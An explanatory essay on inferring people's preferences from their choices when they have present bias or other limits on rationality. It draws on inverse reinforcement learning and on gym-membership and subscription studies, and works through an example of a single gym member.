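# Inferring human preferences from behaviour when people have limited self-control and bounded rationality

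## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases and careers, and computer scientists build algorithms that infer them from clicks, driving and conversation. A gym contract shows why this is difficult. Suppose a gym sells a yearly membership and a monthly one that costs more per month but can be cancelled at any time. A new member picks the monthly contract. She may doubt that she will still need the gym in six months because her job might move. She may know that she is unreliable about exercise and want to be able to stop paying when she stops going. Or she may be overconfident about cancelling, and will let the payments run for months after her last visit. An observer who sees only her choice can't tell which explanation is right. This problem arises with real gyms,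 where monthly members have stayed enrolled longer than members who committed to a year.

### Running a choice model backwards

To infer what a person wants from what they do, an observer needs a choice model, which is a rule that turns the person's values and beliefs into actions. The observer, called a learner if it is an algorithm, is looking for a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for the actions that earn the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

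Inferring preferences from behaviour is practical because people can often do a task without being able to specify the trade-offs it involves. Plenty of people can drive, for example, but hardly anyone can write down how a self-driving car should weigh its distance from other cars against the speed limit and arrival time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

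One common way to do the inference is Bayes' rule:

P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the probability the learner assigned to a reward function before seeing any behaviour. The middle term is the choice model, which gives the probability of these choices if the person had that reward function. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the reward functions add up to one, gives the probability the learner should assign to each reward function after seeing the behaviour.

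If the choice model allowed no mistakes, a single slip would give the true reward function a probability of zero. So most learners assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses better options more often, and the probability of choosing option a, whose value is V(a), is

P(a) = exp(α × V(a)) / Σ exp(α × V(b)), where the sum runs over every available option b.

The rationality coefficient α sets how strongly choices favour the better option. If tea is worth 3 to someone and coffee is worth 2, she picks tea 73% of the time when α = 1, about 95% of the time when α = 3, and 50% of the time when α = 0.

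The same model can be used to infer what she values from what she orders. A learner assumes α = 1 and thinks it equally likely that tea is worth one unit more than coffee or one unit less. After watching her order tea once, it assigns a 73% probability to tea being worth more. Each further tea multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each coffee divides them by the same amount. Three teas in a row therefore bring the odds to roughly 20 to 1, and a coffee after that lowers them only to about 7 to 1. Even in this simple case, the learner can't infer both α and the difference in value, because only their product affects her choices. A person who picks tea 73% of the time might have a difference of 1 and α = 1, or a difference of 2 and α = 0.5, so the learner has to fix one of them by assumption.

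Economists arrived at the same formula separately. They call it multinomial logit and use it in dynamic discrete choice models, which explain sequences of decisions such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust show that the mathematics of the two fields is nearly the same. The fields explain the randomness differently, however. In the economists' models, the person always takes the best option, but the analyst can't see everything that makes it best, such as a sore throat or a bad night. In the Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the stray coffee is a mistake. The two explanations can fit the data equally well but imply different answers about whether she would have been better off with tea that day.

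Researchers have also applied the formula well beyond watching people act. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, treats comparisons, physical corrections to a robot's arm and pressing its off switch as approximately rational choices from a set of options. A person who switches a robot off could have left it on, so a learner can look for a reward function that would make switching it off the better choice.

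### Four limits on rational choice

All this depends heavily on one assumption about error. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that economists should start from people's actual limits of information, time and computing power, and that a person with such limits will often settle for an option that is good enough. This idea, called bounded rationality, has been familiar for seventy years, yet Rawat and Rust still find "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people. Separating four limits helps a learner, because each one distorts the evidence differently.

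Noise is the mildest. A hand slips, or attention wanders, and the resulting errors have no particular direction. The Boltzmann formula copes with these.

False beliefs are harder to account for, because they can lead a person to make the same mistake every time. Rawat and Rust point to research on professional tennis players, whose serving is not quite optimal. The researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, so they attributed the errors to mistaken beliefs about which serves work. The goal is seldom known in advance like this. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tend not to notice ice and therefore plan as though the road were dry. A learner that assumes full attention has to attribute the risky route to the driver's preferences, and might infer that the driver doesn't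 much mind hitting a parked car. Banerjee and colleagues could often infer the drivers' habits of attention from their driving. But they estimated a habit of ignoring parked cars, the more serious habit, less accurately than a habit of ignoring traffic cones, because the penalty for hitting a car tends to make drivers notice it whatever their habit.

People who plan only a short way ahead weigh the next few steps and guess at the rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard learner, which assumes that people plan over the whole future, with one that lets planning depth vary from moment to moment. Participants crossed a simulated road on foot or overtook cars on a simulated highway. On episodes not used for training, the variable-depth learner correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians'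 actions, compared with 55% for the standard learner, and 72% of the drivers' actions, compared with 63%. However, the two learners inferred consistent reward functions, so in these tasks the better choice model improved predictions more than it changed the conclusions about what people wanted.

A person with weak self-control has the facts and can foresee the consequences, but still does what she had resolved not to do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette.

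Suppose a Boltzmann learner with α = 1 starts with even odds between two possibilities, that smoking is worth one unit more to this smoker than abstaining or one unit less. Each day she smokes multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by 2.7, so after thirty days they are about ten trillion to one. Even if the learner assumes her choices are much noisier, with α = 0.1, the odds reach 20 to 1 after a month and keep growing. With two options and any α above zero, the model always gives the better option a probability above one half, so it cannot represent someone who tends to choose the worse option.

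So more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Checking its predictions would not reveal the problem, because it correctly predicts that she will smoke tomorrow. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can predict well and still fail to identify what the person values. This problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between the choice model a learner assumes and the way people actually choose.

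The smoker's thirty cigarettes cannot rule out that she prefers smoking and doesn't mean it when she says she wants to quit. Ruling that out takes another kind of evidence, such as her paying for a commitment contract (an agreement that restricts or penalises her own later choices). There are proofs that choices alone do not in general separate a preference from a bias.

### Present bias

To do better, a learner needs a choice model in which people give in to temptation systematically. The one that economists use most is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Robert Strotz had analysed in 1955 how a person's plans can come apart merely because time passes. The simple form now in use, as Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, sets it out, goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997. A person at time t values a stream of outcomes u as

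U = u(t) + βδ u(t+1) + βδ² u(t+2) + βδ³ u(t+3) + ...

The weights on successive periods are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², and so on. The long-run discount factor δ captures ordinary impatience, reducing the weight by the same proportion for each period of delay. The present-bias factor β, which is below 1, further reduces the weight on everything that is not immediate. If β = 1, the model reduces to ordinary discounting.

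The effect is a preference reversal. Let β = 0.8 and δ = 0.999 per day, and treat dollars as units of value. A person offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 0.8 × 0.999 × 110 = 87.9 and takes the $100. If she is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, she compares 77.6 with 85.3 and prefers to wait for the $110. But once the 30 days have passed, the $100 is available immediately and she prefers it, even though nothing else has changed.

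Only the pair of choices reveals her present bias. A person with no present bias but a very low δ, about 0.8 per day, would also take the $100 today. However, he would still choose the earlier $100 if both payments were moved back a month, and he would not change his mind later. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, ran into this problem when they added β and δ to the economists' logit model. They could estimate the product βδ precisely, but β and δ separately only poorly, and they suggest basing the estimation on reversals instead.

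### What people expect of themselves

People with present bias may not foresee it. Write β̂ for the present bias a person believes she has, the factor she expects to apply in future choices. A naive person expects no bias (β̂ = 1), a sophisticated person predicts it correctly (β̂ = β), and a partially naive person is somewhere in between. In the example above, a naive person predicts today that on day 30 she will wait for the $110. A sophisticated person predicts that she will take the $100, and might pay a little to have that option removed. A partially naive person can make the same mistake as a naive one. The reversal happens whenever β is below about 0.91, so someone with β = 0.8 and β̂ = 0.95 wrongly predicts that she will wait.

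In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin worked out how people's awareness of their own self-control problems changes their behaviour, and found that it does not always help. Suppose a form takes 10 units of effort to fill in today and one unit more for each day of delay. With β = 0.8 (and δ = 1, for simplicity), doing it tomorrow feels like 8.8 units, so a naive person puts it off, expecting to do it then. The next day she compares 11 with 9.6 and puts it off again. If the deadline is the tenth day, she ends up spending 19 units. A sophisticated person foresees that she would keep putting it off, which gives her a reason to start sooner.

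When the activity is pleasant, the naive person can do better than the sophisticated one. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 6 this year, 10 next year and 16 the year after, and β is 0.5. Someone without present bias waits for the 16. The naive person compares 6 now with half of 16 and also waits, but next year she compares 10 with 8 and opens the bottle. The sophisticated person knows she would open it next year, so she compares 6 now with half of 10 and drinks it at once. All three like old wine equally well, but a learner that left out β and β̂ would attribute three different tastes to them.

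### How large is the bias?

Estimates of β vary with the type of reward, so a learner cannot simply plug in one value. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.905 to 0.972. For other rewards the average was 0.750, with an interval from 0.643 to 0.857. Among these other rewards, the bias was weaker for effort than for things such as real consumption. Part of the gap between money and other rewards probably arises because people do not consume money when they receive it. In the example above, a β of 0.938 gives tomorrow's $110 a weight of about 103, and the reversal disappears.

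Those intervals describe uncertainty about the average, and the individual studies vary much more. An earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), covered 62 papers. Of its estimates of β for money, 57% showed present bias, 36% did not differ significantly from 1, and 7% showed a bias towards the future. Other reviews find less present bias. According to *Temptation* (2024), Imai, Rutter and Camerer's 2021 meta-analysis found no present bias for money and a β between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort. It included only studies in which people divide a reward or a task between two dates. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University, collected 1,050 estimates and found a β of about 0.95 to 0.99 after correcting for publication bias.

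The experiments may also understate temptation. Researchers commonly ask for many decisions and then carry out one at random, so any single decision probably won't count. Reddinger (2025) estimated β at 0.895, a typical figure, when each decision about a workload had a 10% chance of taking effect. When the decision was certain to take effect, the estimate fell to 0.281. This is an extreme result from one experiment, but it matters because a learner usually observes choices that do take effect.

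Estimates of β̂ are rarer, and they disagree. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 people choose over seven weeks how much dull transcription to do, now or later, and predict their own choices. They estimated β at 0.83 and found that participants understood only 9 to 18% of their present bias, which would put β̂ near 0.98. Cerrone and co-authors (2026) ran a three-day online version in which people chose about 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate and predicted that they would choose about 10% fewer. They estimated β for effort at 0.70 to 0.79 and β̂ at 0.80 to 0.88. A learner using β̂ from the first experiment would treat the new gym member as almost unaware of her own habits when she signed, while one using β̂ from the second would assume she had a fair idea of them.

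## What gym members bought and how often they went

To tell whether a gym contract suited a new member, an observer needs to know both which contract she chose and how often she went. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses contract and attendance records for 7,752 people who joined one of three health clubs in New England from April 1997. At each visit the member dropped her card in a basket at the front desk, and an employee swiped it while she exercised. The clubs had reason to record attendance carefully because they reported it to the employers who subsidised many of the memberships.

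### The menu

At the two larger clubs, a member without a subsidy could pay in three ways. The monthly contract cost $70 to $85 a month and renewed automatically until she cancelled in person or by letter. The annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee, paid up front, and expired after twelve months unless she signed up again. She could also pay $12 per visit or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. The third club offered the same options at lower prices.

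The monthly contract costs $85 a month and the annual contract costs $850, so the monthly one is cheaper for anyone who leaves within nine months and more expensive for anyone who stays longer than ten. $85 buys eight and a half visits with a pass, so someone who goes less than about twice a week is better off with passes than with either contract. Everyone in the study had taken out one of the two contracts, and 89% started with the monthly one.

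### What the records showed

Employers subsidised about half of the memberships, so DellaVigna and Malmendier measured overpayment mainly among the 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, these members paid an average of $75.26 and went 4.36 times a month. That is $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 using a pass. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit, even if they had gone just as often. Over their whole membership, the monthly members who joined earliest spent $1,423 on average, about $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes. Annual members also overpaid in their first year, at $15.22 a visit, but roughly broke even over their whole membership. Their contract expired automatically, which limited how much they overpaid.

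The clubs had not asked members how often they expected to go, so DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall and asked those who used a health club how many visits they expected to make the next month. The average answer was 9.5, while members of the New England clubs averaged about 4.2. These are different people on opposite coasts, and nobody checked how often the Californians went. Still, average attendance was below 4.75 visits in 23 of the 24 groups that DellaVigna and Malmendier formed by age, sex and club, so a group of gym-goers who averaged 9.5 would have been unusual. The forecast would also explain why members chose a flat fee of $85, since 9.5 visits would justify it. When the interviewers told people to suppose that they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass.

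Monthly members were slow to leave as well. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, and she paid $187 for those months. For a fifth of members, the gap was at least four months. The measure understates the gap because it ignores part-months. For example, a member who last came on 10 March and whose membership ended on 30 April counts as having waited one month.

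The most surprising finding is that monthly members were more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months. About 46% of monthly members remained, after DellaVigna and Malmendier adjusted for age, sex, type of membership and joining date, compared with about 40% of annual members. Annual members might have been expected to stay longer, because keener people tended to choose the annual contract and went 10% more often than monthly members in their second to fourth months. People usually quote the gap of 6.6 percentage points as a relative difference of 17%. Without the adjustment the gap was 4.8 points, and a year later it was too small to distinguish from zero. Reluctance to commit to another whole year can't explain the result, because annual members who switched to a monthly contract counted as staying.

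Attendance over time fits the same pattern. Monthly members went 20% more often in their first six months than the remaining members did in the next six, even though anyone who had lost interest could cancel. Annual members who renewed went more often in their second year than the whole group had in its first, though the full-price comparison includes only 35 renewers. Monthly members who paid more per visit also tended to take longer to cancel later. The correlation was modest, at about 0.19, but it suggests that one trait might explain both the overpayment and the delay.

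### Rival explanations

Poor self-control is only one possible explanation for the members' behaviour. The table shows which explanations DellaVigna and Malmendier think can account for the four main findings.

| Explanation | Overpaying per visit | Expecting too many visits | Cancelling late | Monthly members staying longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost or dislike of paying per visit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
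| Forgetting to cancel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sophisticated present bias | Yes | No | No | No |
| Naive present bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overestimated efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales pressure | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |

Risk aversion is a poor explanation for choosing a flat fee. The fee makes the bill predictable, but the sums are only tens of dollars a month, and few people should need insurance against variation that small.

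Paying by the visit took little effort too. Buying a pass meant filling in a simple form, which could explain the choice of a membership only if members valued those few minutes at more than $70. Some members may dislike feeling that each session costs them money, or may enjoy belonging to a club. These tastes could justify overpaying, and perhaps keeping an unused membership. They don't explain why members on monthly contracts stayed enrolled longer than those on annual ones. If anything, the annual contract should appeal more to people who like to feel committed.

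Forgetting explains the later behaviour better. A forgetful member keeps paying under the monthly contract because it renews automatically, whereas the annual contract lapses unless she renews it. But a member who knows she is forgetful should be wary of automatic renewal, and about nine in ten members chose it. The explanation therefore works only if people underestimate how forgetful they are, and even then it doesn't explain why they expected to visit so often.

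Sales pressure is harder to rule out. People who attend this rarely are more profitable on a flat fee, so staff had a reason to recommend one. They might also have kept quiet about the passes. DellaVigna and Malmendier could test that possibility because one health insurer told its members they could have either 20% off the flat-rate contracts or visits at $6 each. The 1,566 who took the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit, and not knowing about the cheaper option can't explain their choice. Staff might have persuaded them face to face, although members could cancel by letter, and staff could press annual members to renew just as easily as monthly ones.

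The remaining explanation is present bias. Exercise takes effort now and its benefits come later, so a present-biased member will skip sessions she had planned to attend. A sophisticated member, who foresees this, might deliberately overpay for a flat fee because it makes each visit free and removes one excuse for staying at home. But she would also forecast her visits correctly, and one can calculate whether she would take more than two months to send a cancellation letter.

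### How long present bias can delay a letter

In DellaVigna and Malmendier's model, cancelling takes effort worth k dollars, and k varies from day to day because some days are busier. A member can cancel today or wait in the hope of an easier day, but each day of delay loses her s dollars. If she pays $70 a month and never goes, s is 70/30, or $2.33. If she goes four times a month, passes for those visits would cost her $40, so s is (70 − 40)/30, or $1.

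For a member without present bias, the average delay in days, E[T], has an upper limit:

E[T] ≤ max(4, k₂₀ / s)

Here k₂₀ is the effort that cancelling takes on the hardest day in the easiest fifth of days, and the formula assumes that cancelling takes no effort on the very easiest day. If the member would cancel on any day in that fifth, she has to wait four days on average. If she would let one of those days pass, the money she expects to lose by waiting, E[T] × s, must be less than the effort she could hope to save, which is at most k₂₀. DellaVigna and Malmendier set k₂₀ at $10, the value of an hour on a calm day. A member who never goes should then cancel within 4.3 days on average, and one who goes four times a month within ten days.

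Sophisticated present bias hardly changes this. The effort is immediate and the savings come later, so k₂₀ in the formula becomes k₂₀/β. With β = 0.8, the limits rise to about 5 days and 12.5 days.

DellaVigna and Malmendier then solved the full problem for a member who loses $1 a day and for whom the effort of cancelling averages $15, with a standard deviation of $2. A sophisticated member takes about 5 days to cancel with β = 0.8, and less than 15 even with β = 0.5. A naive member with β = 0.7 takes more than 60 days, and has about a one in five chance of taking more than 120. Both figures for the naive member match the clubs' records.

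Naivety makes so much difference because the naive member believes that from tomorrow she will act like someone without present bias. With these numbers, such a person would cancel on any day when the effort was below about $15.40, which is more than half of all days. The naive member therefore expects waiting to cost about $15.40 in all, counting both the lost dollar and the effort. Because all of that lies in the future, with β = 0.7 it feels like $10.80. She cancels today only if today's effort is below $10.80, which happens on about one day in sixty. Tomorrow she makes the same comparison, again believing that her present bias will be gone the day after. A sophisticated member knows that she would keep hesitating and losing money, so she expects waiting to cost more and cancels sooner.

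The match depends on how much the effort of cancelling varies and on how much the member loses each day. In a footnote, DellaVigna and Malmendier say that the naive model stops fitting if the effort varies much more from day to day. With a standard deviation of $4 instead of $2, easy days are common enough that the same naive member would cancel after about eleven days. The clubs' records measure delay from a member's last visit, when she is losing at least $2.33 a day, and at that rate the model predicts that she would cancel in about two weeks. To get 60 days, one has to assume either that her bias is stronger or that she still expects to start going again and so underestimates her losses. The second assumption is quite believable given the forecasts, but β = 0.7 is still only one value that can produce the observed delay, not a measurement of how biased these members were.

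### The same behaviour without a self-control problem

Another explanation fits the findings as well as naive present bias does. A member might have no trouble with self-control but overestimate how efficient she will be. She expects to catch up on her paperwork soon and have three free evenings a week, but work overruns, as it did last month. She too would forecast too many visits and choose the flat-fee membership, and she would put off cancelling because she always expects to have more time next week.

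DellaVigna and Malmendier name overconfidence about self-control and overconfidence about efficiency as the leading explanations, and accept that both predict the same behaviour here. In an earlier version of the paper, *Overestimating Self-Control*, they preferred overconfidence about future patience and listed efficiency among the alternatives. The two explanations imply different preferences on an evening when a member skips the gym. A present-biased member who overestimated her self-control would, by her own standards, have done better to go, whereas one who overestimated her efficiency may have been right to stay at work. The second member's only mistake was her choice of membership.

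### What a gym should charge people who overestimate themselves

A gym can profit from its customers' overconfidence without knowing which kind they have. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) works out the most profitable contract for a firm whose customers overestimate their future self-control and whose product, like exercise, takes effort now and brings benefits later. The contract charges less for each visit than the visit costs the firm, and recovers the money through a flat fee. It also renews automatically and is a little troublesome to cancel.

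Suppose a customer expects to make 9.5 visits a month but will make only 4.2. The gym cuts its price per visit by $1 and raises its monthly fee by $9.50. She thinks she comes out even, but she saves only $4.20 on visits, so the gym gains $5.30 a month from her, less the cost of any extra visits that the lower price encourages. The gym can repeat this trade until visits are free. Going further would mean paying people to attend, which would be harder to administer. Automatic renewal exploits the same error. A customer who is sure she will cancel promptly sees no drawback in a contract that renews until she cancels, so she won't ask for a discount to accept it.

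Contracts in the Boston area look much like this. Of 97 clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed by automatic debit until the member cancelled, and 90 offered an annual one. Neither type charged for visits. But this resemblance is only weak evidence that customers are naive. Sophisticated customers also like free visits, because these help them to go, and people who exercise every day like them because per-visit fees would add up.

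### Forecasts and visits from the same people

The mall survey was the weakest part of the original evidence, and later researchers have collected much better data. For *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, asked them how often they would go over the next four weeks, and then counted their visits. Without any payment for going, members forecast 11.5 visits on average and made 7.2. With a payment of $7 a visit, they forecast 17.7 and made 13.3. The members had already had time to learn their own habits. They had averaged 6.9 visits over the previous four weeks, so repeating that number would have given a far better forecast of their visits without payment.

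In an earlier experiment with 836 new gym members, reported in *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues also found substantial overconfidence about how often members would go. According to Quartz, the average new member predicted three visits a week but made about two in the first week and only one a week after eight weeks.

The Midwestern experiment also helps show whether members misjudge their self-control or only their free time, which the New England records did not settle. Carrera and colleagues asked members how much they would value various payments for attendance. Offered $1 a visit, members expected to make 12.9 visits and earn about $13, yet on average they valued the offer at $18.30. Someone who had only overestimated her free time would value it at no more than the money she expected to earn. Valuing it more highly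 makes sense for someone who wants an incentive to exercise more. Some of the excess may reflect politeness towards the researchers, since it was unusually large for the smallest payment. When Carrera and colleagues excluded that payment, members were still willing to give up about $1.78 for each extra visit they expected an incentive to produce.

So these gym members knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. Carrera and colleagues used the forecasts, visits and valuations to estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average believed value, β̂, of 0.84. Members therefore foresaw about a third of their bias. They were rather more aware of it than the people who transcribed text for Augenblick and Rabin were of theirs.

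Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, suggest that people keep making this mistake despite years of missed sessions because they misremember how often they went. In further answers from the same experiment, members remembered going to the gym on about 32% of days, but had gone on about 23%. They were more likely to remember a day at the gym than a day away from it, by at least 19 percentage points. The members who most overestimated their past visits also overestimated their future visits more. Their present bias was about as strong as other members', but they were aware of only about a quarter of it, compared with about half for the rest. Sial and colleagues concluded that overoptimism about free time and hassle could not produce all of these patterns. This is good evidence that limited self-control plays some part at this gym, though members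 may also be overoptimistic about their free time.

### Whether subscribers foresee their own inertia

Failing to cancel is a separate mistake from failing to exercise. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines it directly for other kinds of subscription, using records from a large American payment card network. When a card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to enter new details to keep a subscription, so a customer who does nothing that month loses it. Cancellations jumped in that month at all ten services studied, which included entertainment, security and newspapers. Many customers had evidently been paying for subscriptions they would not have chosen again.

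Einav and colleagues estimated how much customers' inertia raised sellers' revenue under two different assumptions. If customers don't think about their subscriptions in most months, inertia raised revenue by 87% on average, and the average customer considered whether to cancel in only about 18% of months. If customers do think about it each month but find cancelling a nuisance, inertia raised revenue by 120%. The card records are consistent with both assumptions, but Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more. Under the inattention assumption, the effect ranged from 14% to more than 200% across services.

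All of these estimates are based on people who had already signed up. They show how slow subscribers are to cancel, but not whether those subscribers had expected to be slow. To find out, a researcher has to observe people before they subscribe and compare how they respond to contracts that do and don't exploit inertia.

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment with 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper. In 2018, readers who reached the paper's paywall were offered a trial of two or four weeks, either free or for €0.99. For some, chosen at random, the trial became a subscription at €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that, unless they cancelled. For the others, the trial ended automatically, and they could continue with a click. A reader who was sure she would cancel on time would have no reason to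 care whether her trial renewed automatically.

Readers who saw the automatically renewing offer were 35% less likely than the other group to take out any subscription during the trial period, and 23% less likely to do so at any point in the trial or the following 20 months. Those who did accept behaved much like the gym members. For several months after the trial, the renewal group as a whole spent more days subscribed than the other group, although it had started with fewer subscribers. Most of this extra time went unused. In a subsample whose reading Miller and colleagues could follow, more than half of those still subscribed under automatic renewal never opened the site in the two weeks after their trial.

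Miller and colleagues fitted a model to these choices in which some readers cancel promptly and others are inert. They estimated that about 46% were inert, and that an inert reader who wanted to cancel had an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. Such a reader would pay for nearly six unwanted months on average, so one who knows this about herself has good reason to refuse even a free trial. By their main estimate, 92% of inert readers knew this about themselves and the other 8% were naive. The naive share was as high as 17% when they fitted the model to other groups of subscribers.

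Miller and colleagues raise the most serious challenge to the usual reading of the gym study. They point out that a sample of existing customers contains too many naive people, because sophisticated people avoid a contract that will trap them, while naive people accept it and then fail to leave. They estimate that naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal at the newspaper as among its readers in general. The New England records could be distorted in the same way, because the clubs did not track visits by people who used passes and had no record of people who read the contract and went home. A careful person who knew that she would never get round to cancelling may well have been in one of those groups. The Midwestern forecasts could be distorted too, since they also come from existing members.

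The newspaper result also has weaknesses. The model treats every inert reader as either fully naive or fully sophisticated, because the experiment could not distinguish degrees of naivety. Someone who expects to be a month late but is six months late has to be classed as one or the other, and the gym forecasts suggest that such people are common. Some readers may also have turned down the renewing offer because it made them distrust the paper. Miller and colleagues account for this and estimate the effect at only about three cents a month, but they also find that the offer permanently deterred some promising readers.

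Selection can explain why naive people are more common in gyms than in the general public, but not the members' own errors, since the same people who forecast 11.5 visits made only 7.2. The two literatures also measure slightly different kinds of self-knowledge. A person may refuse a free newspaper because she knows she never cancels anything, yet sincerely believe that she will exercise three times a week.

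## What a learner would conclude from one gym member

Suppose a learner has to advise a hypothetical gym member, and it knows which contract she chose, that she expected to go 9.5 times a month and that she went 4.17 times. Both figures are averages from DellaVigna and Malmendier. The first is what people surveyed in a mall forecast, and the second is how often members of the New England clubs went. Few real members fit this example exactly. Among those paying full price for a monthly contract, the median was 3.5 visits a month in the first six months, and about one in ten went as often as the forecast.

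The gym member can pay either $80 a month or $10 a visit. On each of 30 days, the effort of going is equivalent to losing between $0 and $120, with every amount equally likely. It might be $5 on a free evening and $110 on the evening before a deadline. Each visit improves her later health by an amount worth b dollars, which the learner has to infer. If she has paid the monthly fee and has no present bias, she goes whenever the effort is below b. That happens on b/120 of the days, so she makes b/4 visits a month on average.

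### Assuming no bias

On the days when such a person goes, the effort averages b/2, so each visit leaves her b/2 better off and a month of visits leaves her b²/8 better off. Paying by the visit takes $10 off the benefit each time. Her monthly gain is therefore:

Flat fee: b²/8 − 80

Paying per visit: (b − 10)²/8

The flat fee is the better choice only if b is above $37. A learner that assumes the member is unbiased infers from the contract that a visit is worth at least $37 to her, and predicts at least nine visits a month.

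But she makes 4.17 visits a month, which implies that b is only $16.70. At that value the flat fee loses her $45 a month, while paying per visit would have gained her about $6. No single value of b fits both the contract and the visits, so the learner has to treat one of them as noise. It will probably disregard the contract, because she chose it only once but decides every day whether to go. She makes 25 visits in six months. If b were $37, she should have made about 55, and the chance of 25 or fewer would be below one in a million. Random errors in her daily choices can't explain the gap either, because the effort exceeds $37 on most days, so errors would add more visits than they removed.

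The learner concludes that she doesn't care much about exercise and once picked the wrong contract. If it had seen only the contract, it would have made the opposite mistake. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that without attendance records they would have concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week, and overstated how much joining a gym improves health.

### Assuming present bias

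*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a small example to show how someone could sensibly buy a gym membership and then not use it. Buying is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. The person divides anything one step away by 2 and anything two steps away by 3. This is hyperbolic discounting, which produces the same kind of reversal as β. Before she buys, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she goes ahead. After she buys, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. A sophisticated person would foresee this and not buy the membership.

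Buying a membership and then staying away therefore points to naivety in this example. The learner still can't tell exactly how much the member values exercise, since she would do the same for any benefit between 27 and 32.

The member with the $80 contract gives a learner more to work with. If she is naive, she expects to go whenever the effort is below b, but when the day comes she goes only if it is below β × b. Her forecast of 9.5 visits gives b = $38. Her 4.17 visits give β × b = $16.70, so β is 0.44. These values also explain the contract, because $38 is just above the $37 at which the flat fee starts to look worthwhile. (At sign-up all the effort and benefits lie ahead. If the first bill does too, β scales everything equally and doesn't affect which contract she prefers.)

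Without the forecast, the learner could conclude from the contract and the visits only that β is at most 0.45. Even with the forecast, the learner has to assume that the member is fully naive, because the forecast and the visits determine only the ratio of β to β̂. If she is partially naive, with β̂ = 0.84, the average that Carrera and colleagues estimated for gym members, then b is about $45 and β is 0.37.

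### Assuming a false belief about effort

Now suppose the member has no present bias but misjudges how busy she will be. She believes the effort of going never exceeds $120, but it runs up to about $273 because work so often overruns. With b = $38, she again forecasts 9.5 visits and chooses the flat fee. She goes whenever the effort is below $38, which happens on 38/273 of days, or 4.17 times a month.

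This explanation fits exactly as well as present bias did, because $273 is $120 divided by 0.44. Going when the effort is below 0.44 × $38 on a scale that ends at $120 is the same as going when it is below $38 on a scale that ends at $273. Even ten years of attendance records would not distinguish the two explanations. Mixtures of the two also fit. If β is 0.55, as Carrera and colleagues estimated, the effort would have to run up to about $150. Skalse and Abate prove that this general kind of ambiguity persists even with unlimited data.

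There are other candidates too. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose patience varies at random and who may overestimate how patient they will be. The borrowers' preferences are consistent over time, yet a limiting case of the model corresponds to a fully naive present-biased person.

### The same data, different advice

The table shows each contract's monthly value to her under each assumption, judged by long-run benefit. That standard is debatable when a person's choices conflict.

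| Assumption | Value of a visit (b) | Flat fee | Paying per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | $16.70 | −$45 | $6 |
| Naive present bias | $38 | $43.70 | $41.20 |
| False belief about effort | $38 | −$1 | $43 |

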